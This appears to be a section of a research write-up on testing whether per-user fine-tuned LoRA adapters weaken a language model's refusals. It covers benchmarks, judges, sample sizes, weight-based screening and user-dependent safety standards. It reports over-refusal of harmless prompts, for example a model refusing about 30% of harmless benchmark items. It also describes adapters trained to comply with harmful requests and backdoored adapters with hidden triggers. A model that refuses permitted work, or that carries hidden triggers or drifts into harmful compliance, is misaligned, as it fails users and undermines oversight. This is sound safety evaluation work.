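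### Prompts and judges

XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The safe prompts show whether an adapter has made the model more willing to answer in general or worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the unsafe prompts before training and 90% afterwards. If its refusal rate on the safe prompts falls from 6% to 2%, it has become more willing to answer in general. If that rate rises from 6% to 16%, it has become worse at distinguishing, for example, a question about killing a Python process from one about killing a person.

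Many of XSTest's unsafe prompts are short and mild, so the evaluation should add about 120 plainly criminal requests from another collection, for a total of 320 unsafe prompts. Someone should read these by hand. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* used GPT-4o to pick out malicious prompts, and a manual check agreed with 78 of 100 labels. The evaluation should report scores for XSTest and the added prompts separately, since they can move in opposite directions after the same training.

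One judge model classifies each reply as a refusal or not, and another classifies its content as harmful or harmless. Judges often mislabel one-word replies, so a simple program should first pick out replies that consist only of one of the task's labels, such as a film tag or a digit from 1 to 5. A perplexity score can catch other gibberish. A person should then read about 100 of the replies on which the judges disagree. The results for each model are the shares of refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and replies that make no sense.

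For coherent replies, a better judge would barely improve the test's precision. When Kaplan's judge scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, so adding prompts would help more.

### How many prompts each user needs

If 95 adapters refuse 97% of harmful requests and five refuse only 60%, the mean refusal rate is still 95.15%, so the mean alone would not show that five users have much less safe models. The team should therefore report a result for each user, using enough prompts to measure each adapter reliably.

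Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts n. In simplified form it is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² · V / δ²

where δ is the smallest change that the test should detect and V is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' scores. The two z values depend on how many errors the team accepts. The usual choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real change of size δ four times out of five. The z values are then 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

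To detect a fall in refusals from 98% to 90%, δ is 0.08. If the two models' answers are unrelated, V is the sum of their separate variances:

V = 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.1096

The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1096 / 0.0064, or about 135 prompts per model.

With 100 users, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about five false alarms even if no adapter caused damage. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of users, giving each user's test a false alarm rate of 0.05%. This raises the first z value to 3.48 and the number of prompts to about 320.

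Pairing, in which both models answer the same prompts and the team compares their answers prompt by prompt, can reduce these numbers because a request that is easy for one model to refuse will usually be easy for the other. In the best case, every change goes from refusal to non-refusal, and V falls to δ − δ², or 0.0736 in this example. The table shows how many prompts each model needs in this best case and when the two models' answers are unrelated. A real comparison will usually fall between the two.

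| Fall in refusals | Unrelated answers, one user | Unrelated answers, 100 users | Best case with pairing, one user | Best case with pairing, 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 95% | 586 | 1,393 | 254 | 605 |
| 98% to 90% | 135 | 320 | 91 | 215 |
| 98% to 80% | 44 | 104 | 36 | 86 |

These are approximations and are least reliable when only a few replies change. An exact test for paired answers needs at least six changes in the same direction to reach the 5% level, which takes about 98 prompts instead of 91.

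The smallest drop in refusals that Kaplan's 35 harmful prompts could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Lowering the 23-point limit to eight would take about 300 prompts, because halving the detectable change takes four times as many. The 250 safe prompts in XSTest can reveal a rise in needless refusals of about three points for one user, or seven after correcting for tests of 100 users, if all the changes go the same way.

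Asking each prompt several times also reduces noise, but less than adding new prompts does. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Ten times as many questions would lower it to about 4.2. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

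The average over all users draws on 32,000 answers (320 prompts put to 100 adapters), but these are not independent observations, because a prompt that gets past one adapter will probably get past many others. Miller recommends treating related answers as a cluster when computing the error. In one reading test this made the error three times as large. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that performs paired comparisons and corrects for multiple tests. When the library was applied to a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction.

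The lowest-scoring user in a test will usually score below their true refusal rate. If 100 adapters all had a true refusal rate of 97% on harmful requests, the lowest score on 320 prompts each would still be about 94.6%. Kaplan saw a similar effect when choosing which behaviours to study. A trial run showed an 18-point drop in unselfish answers, and a second run with new questions showed a 12-point drop. The team should therefore retest its lowest-scoring users with new prompts before describing their adapters as damaged.

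A team that finds no damage should report how much damage it could have missed, especially since Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that benign training has inconsistent effects. Kaplan does this with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If refusals fell by one point and the interval runs from a fall of three to a rise of one, the bound is three points. The team can then say that a fall of more than three points is unlikely, which tells readers more than "no significant difference".

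### How many answers the test needs

The table shows answer counts for 100 users and ten control adapters. To save computing time, the tests with history use only the harmful prompts.

| Model | Versions | Prompts each | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 570 | 570 |
| After the shared round | 1 | 570 | 570 |
| Control adapters | 10 | 570 | 5,700 |
| Private adapters | 100 | 570 | 57,000 |
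| Shared model with each user's history | 100 | 320 | 32,000 |
| Private adapters with history | 100 | 320 | 32,000 |
| Total | | | 127,840 |

That is fewer answers than the 209,000 or so behind OPPU's main results, but they are much longer. At 200 tokens each, they total 25.6 million tokens, about 23 times as many as OPPU's. If a graphics processor generates 2,000 tokens a second by handling many requests at once, this takes about three and a half hours. The judges then have to read every answer. Switching between adapters should not add much time, since Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor.

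A two-stage test would need fewer answers. The team first gives every adapter 135 harmful prompts and tests at the uncorrected 5% level, then gives 320 new prompts to each adapter that fails. If ten fail, this takes 16,700 answers instead of 32,000. Because the second stage uses new prompts, the correction only has to cover those ten adapters. The two stages together would detect about three in four real falls in refusal rate from 98% to 90%, slightly fewer than the full test does.

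The starting model and the shared model together need only 1,140 answers, so any team should be able to run at least these.

### Which users to test

OPPU's 100 test users are the ones with the longest histories. They get the most training steps, so they are a sensible choice for finding damage but a poor one for estimating how common it is. A random sample is better for that. If 5% of a service's users have badly damaged adapters, a random sample of ten will miss all of them 60% of the time. The chance of including at least one is

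1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

for a share q of affected users and a sample of n. It takes 59 users to have a 95% chance of including someone from an affected 5%, and 299 users for an affected 1%. A company with a million users would have 10,000 people in that 1%.

A combined sample could include 60 random users, 20 with the longest histories and 20 whose writing is unusual, such as people who post mostly insults. The team should report these groups separately, since only the random group can be used to estimate results for all users.

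Different users' adapters share more than half of their update energy in a small set of directions, which is a reason to look for common damage but not a reason to test fewer people. A small sample would be enough if every adapter affected refusals in much the same way, but the effects of the shared directions may vary between users. Sui and colleagues ranked eight of these directions by how much strengthening each one would help with a given question, then compared the rankings. On movie tagging, the rankings for different users were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.008, compared with 0.145 for two questions from the same user. On news categorization, the figures were 0.059 and 0.400. A direction's effect on refusals might vary this much between people too, though nobody has measured that.

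### Screening adapters without generating answers

A company with a million adapters can't run 320 prompts on each one. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried to predict the outcome from the adapter's weights alone. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that had the same rank as OPPU's and modified the same kinds of matrices. For each adapted matrix, Paul measured the size of the correction, how evenly it was spread over directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier used these numbers to estimate the probability that an adapter had drifted.

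Paul made the healthy adapters by ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers. Most of the others came from direct preference optimization (DPO) on reversed preferences, which rewarded the model for either harmful or unhelpful answers. The adapters rewarded for harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

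The result probably won't carry over to per-user adapters. The classifier scored almost every adapter close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the division between the two groups. The healthy and reversed adapters also came from different training methods, so the classifier may have learned to recognize DPO instead of damage. It gave high scores to the adapters trained to be unhelpful, although they complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests. It also rated a set of adapters made by a different method as healthier than all the DPO ones, even though they produced only gibberish. OPPU trains all its private adapters with the same ordinary method, so the classifier would have to find differences within what Paul treats as a single healthy group. Paul also tested only one small model and only deliberately created drift.

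The size of the correction might still be a useful, simpler measurement. Among the adapters rewarded for harm, it ranked them almost perfectly by harmful compliance (a correlation of about 0.99). Size grows with the number of training steps, so for OPPU it would probably rank users mostly by the length of their histories. Measuring it takes little computation, and a company could use it to decide whose adapter to test first.

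Other screening methods look for different problems or examine different material. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that its method perfectly separated poisoned from harmless adapters on three small models, but the poisoned ones contained a deliberate trigger, such as a rare word that makes the model print a fixed message. Training on film tags would not leave that kind of trace. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores the training data rather than the adapter. For each harmless example, it measures how far training on that example would push the weights in a dangerous direction and subtracts the push in a safe direction. A company could average these scores over a person's history before training the adapter. But in earlier experiments with harmless data, choosing the safest-looking examples reduced the damage without preventing it.

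An evaluation could also measure how likely the model is to begin its reply with a refusal, which nobody appears to have tried on per-user adapters. Miller recommends using next-token probabilities when they are enough to score an answer, because this removes the randomness of sampling. Benign fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals mostly at the first few tokens, so a fall in the probability of openings such as "I can't" could be an early warning. Each prompt would take one pass through the model instead of about 200. The measure would miss refusals in unusual words, and it would wrongly count replies that begin with a refusal and then help anyway as refusals.

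All of these methods need checking against real answers. A team that runs the full test on 100 users could also compute each screening score and report how many of the users with the worst results that score would have found.

### Should every user get the same refusals?

The test so far treats a harmful request as harmful whoever sends it. Some researchers argue that this is the wrong standard. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents U-SafeBench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse requests that are harmless for most people but dangerous for a particular user. In two of its examples, someone with depression asks how much of the sleeping pill zolpidem would be dangerous, and someone convicted of arson asks for the quickest way to start a fire.

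The benchmark has 157 user profiles, 1,507 instructions that are harmful for the specific user and 429 that are harmless. The harmless ones pair the same kinds of instruction with a different profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. The 18 tested models were told who the user was, but refused only 18.6% of the harmful instructions on average. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of the harmless ones. Asking 15 of the models to first work out what they should avoid for the user raised their average refusal rate from 21.3% to 28.0%.

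Later work supports the claim that the user's circumstances matter. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had professionals write profiles of more and less vulnerable clients, then had a judge model score health and financial advice from 1 to 7. For the most vulnerable clients, the same advice scored 5 without the profile and 3 with it. The gap remained even when the question included as many as five facts about the user. The team did not check the scores against human ratings, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that about a quarter of real conversations rated low-risk, drawn from four countries, became high-risk once the rating took the user into account. Between 5.6% and 9.9% of the high-risk conversations became low-risk. Luo and colleagues' survey cites a benchmark in which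 information about the user improved safety scores by 43.2%, and criticizes evaluations that treat safety as the same for everyone.

Gârbacea's "bounded personalization" is closer to a fixed minimum standard for every user. Its universal rules cover accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms others. Gârbacea also calls for safeguards on sensitive topics and with vulnerable people. Gârbacea discusses the argument that shared rules are needed because nobody could audit billions of models that each behave differently, but calls this a false dichotomy, because a system can adapt its style and emphasis to each user while keeping the same core safety constraints for everyone.

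A model that adjusts its refusals to the user may also treat some groups unfairly. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's refusal rates changed with the user's stated age, gender and ethnicity, and that Asian-American users got more refusals than others. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found different refusal rates for personas with similar meanings. A refusal may also be the wrong response to the person with depression, who would be better served by a caring reply that leaves out the dose. U-SafeBench would count such a reply as a success only if the judge classified it as a refusal.

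Some researchers want refusals to vary by design. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, train a hypernetwork that generates an adapter from a list of safety policies, such as those on misinformation, privacy or sexual content. An operator can switch a policy off for some users, for example because of their age or location. With all policies on, the larger of their two models gave safe answers 97.6% of the time, up from 80.0%. They wanted this rate to fall when they switched off the policy relevant to each prompt, and in one comparison it dropped to 90.9%. A test that required a fixed minimum safety rate would count this intended drop as damage, although they report it as a success.

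The table shows which reply each approach would count as a failure.

| Request | Fixed floor | User-dependent safety | Switchable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest way to start a fire, from an ordinary user | Refusing | Refusing | Refusing |
| The same question, from a convicted arsonist | Refusing | Answering | Depends on the user's policies |
| A false news story, from any user | Answering | Answering | Answering if the misinformation policy is on, refusing if it is off |

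For a LaMP-style paper, the fixed floor is the better main measure. LaMP's histories contain film tags and headlines, not medical or criminal records, so a team would have to invent user profiles to apply a user-dependent standard. Comparing refusals on U-SafeBench before and after fine-tuning would also show little for some models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses only 22.8% of the benchmark's harmful instructions before any fine-tuning, which leaves few refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

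A product that does hold such information, such as a health assistant, should add a user-dependent test and report it separately. It could also keep the user-dependent rules out of the adapter. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a filter that builds safety rules from the user's profile and chat history and gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. The filter then allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses it with an alternative, or refuses it outright. It works without changing the model, so a per-user adapter would not alter the filter.

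The three approaches differ much less on accidental changes. Pathmanathan and Huang lower the safety rate only when an operator has switched off a policy, and training an adapter on film tags involves no such choice. If the adapted model then starts writing scam emails it used to refuse, it fails all three standards.
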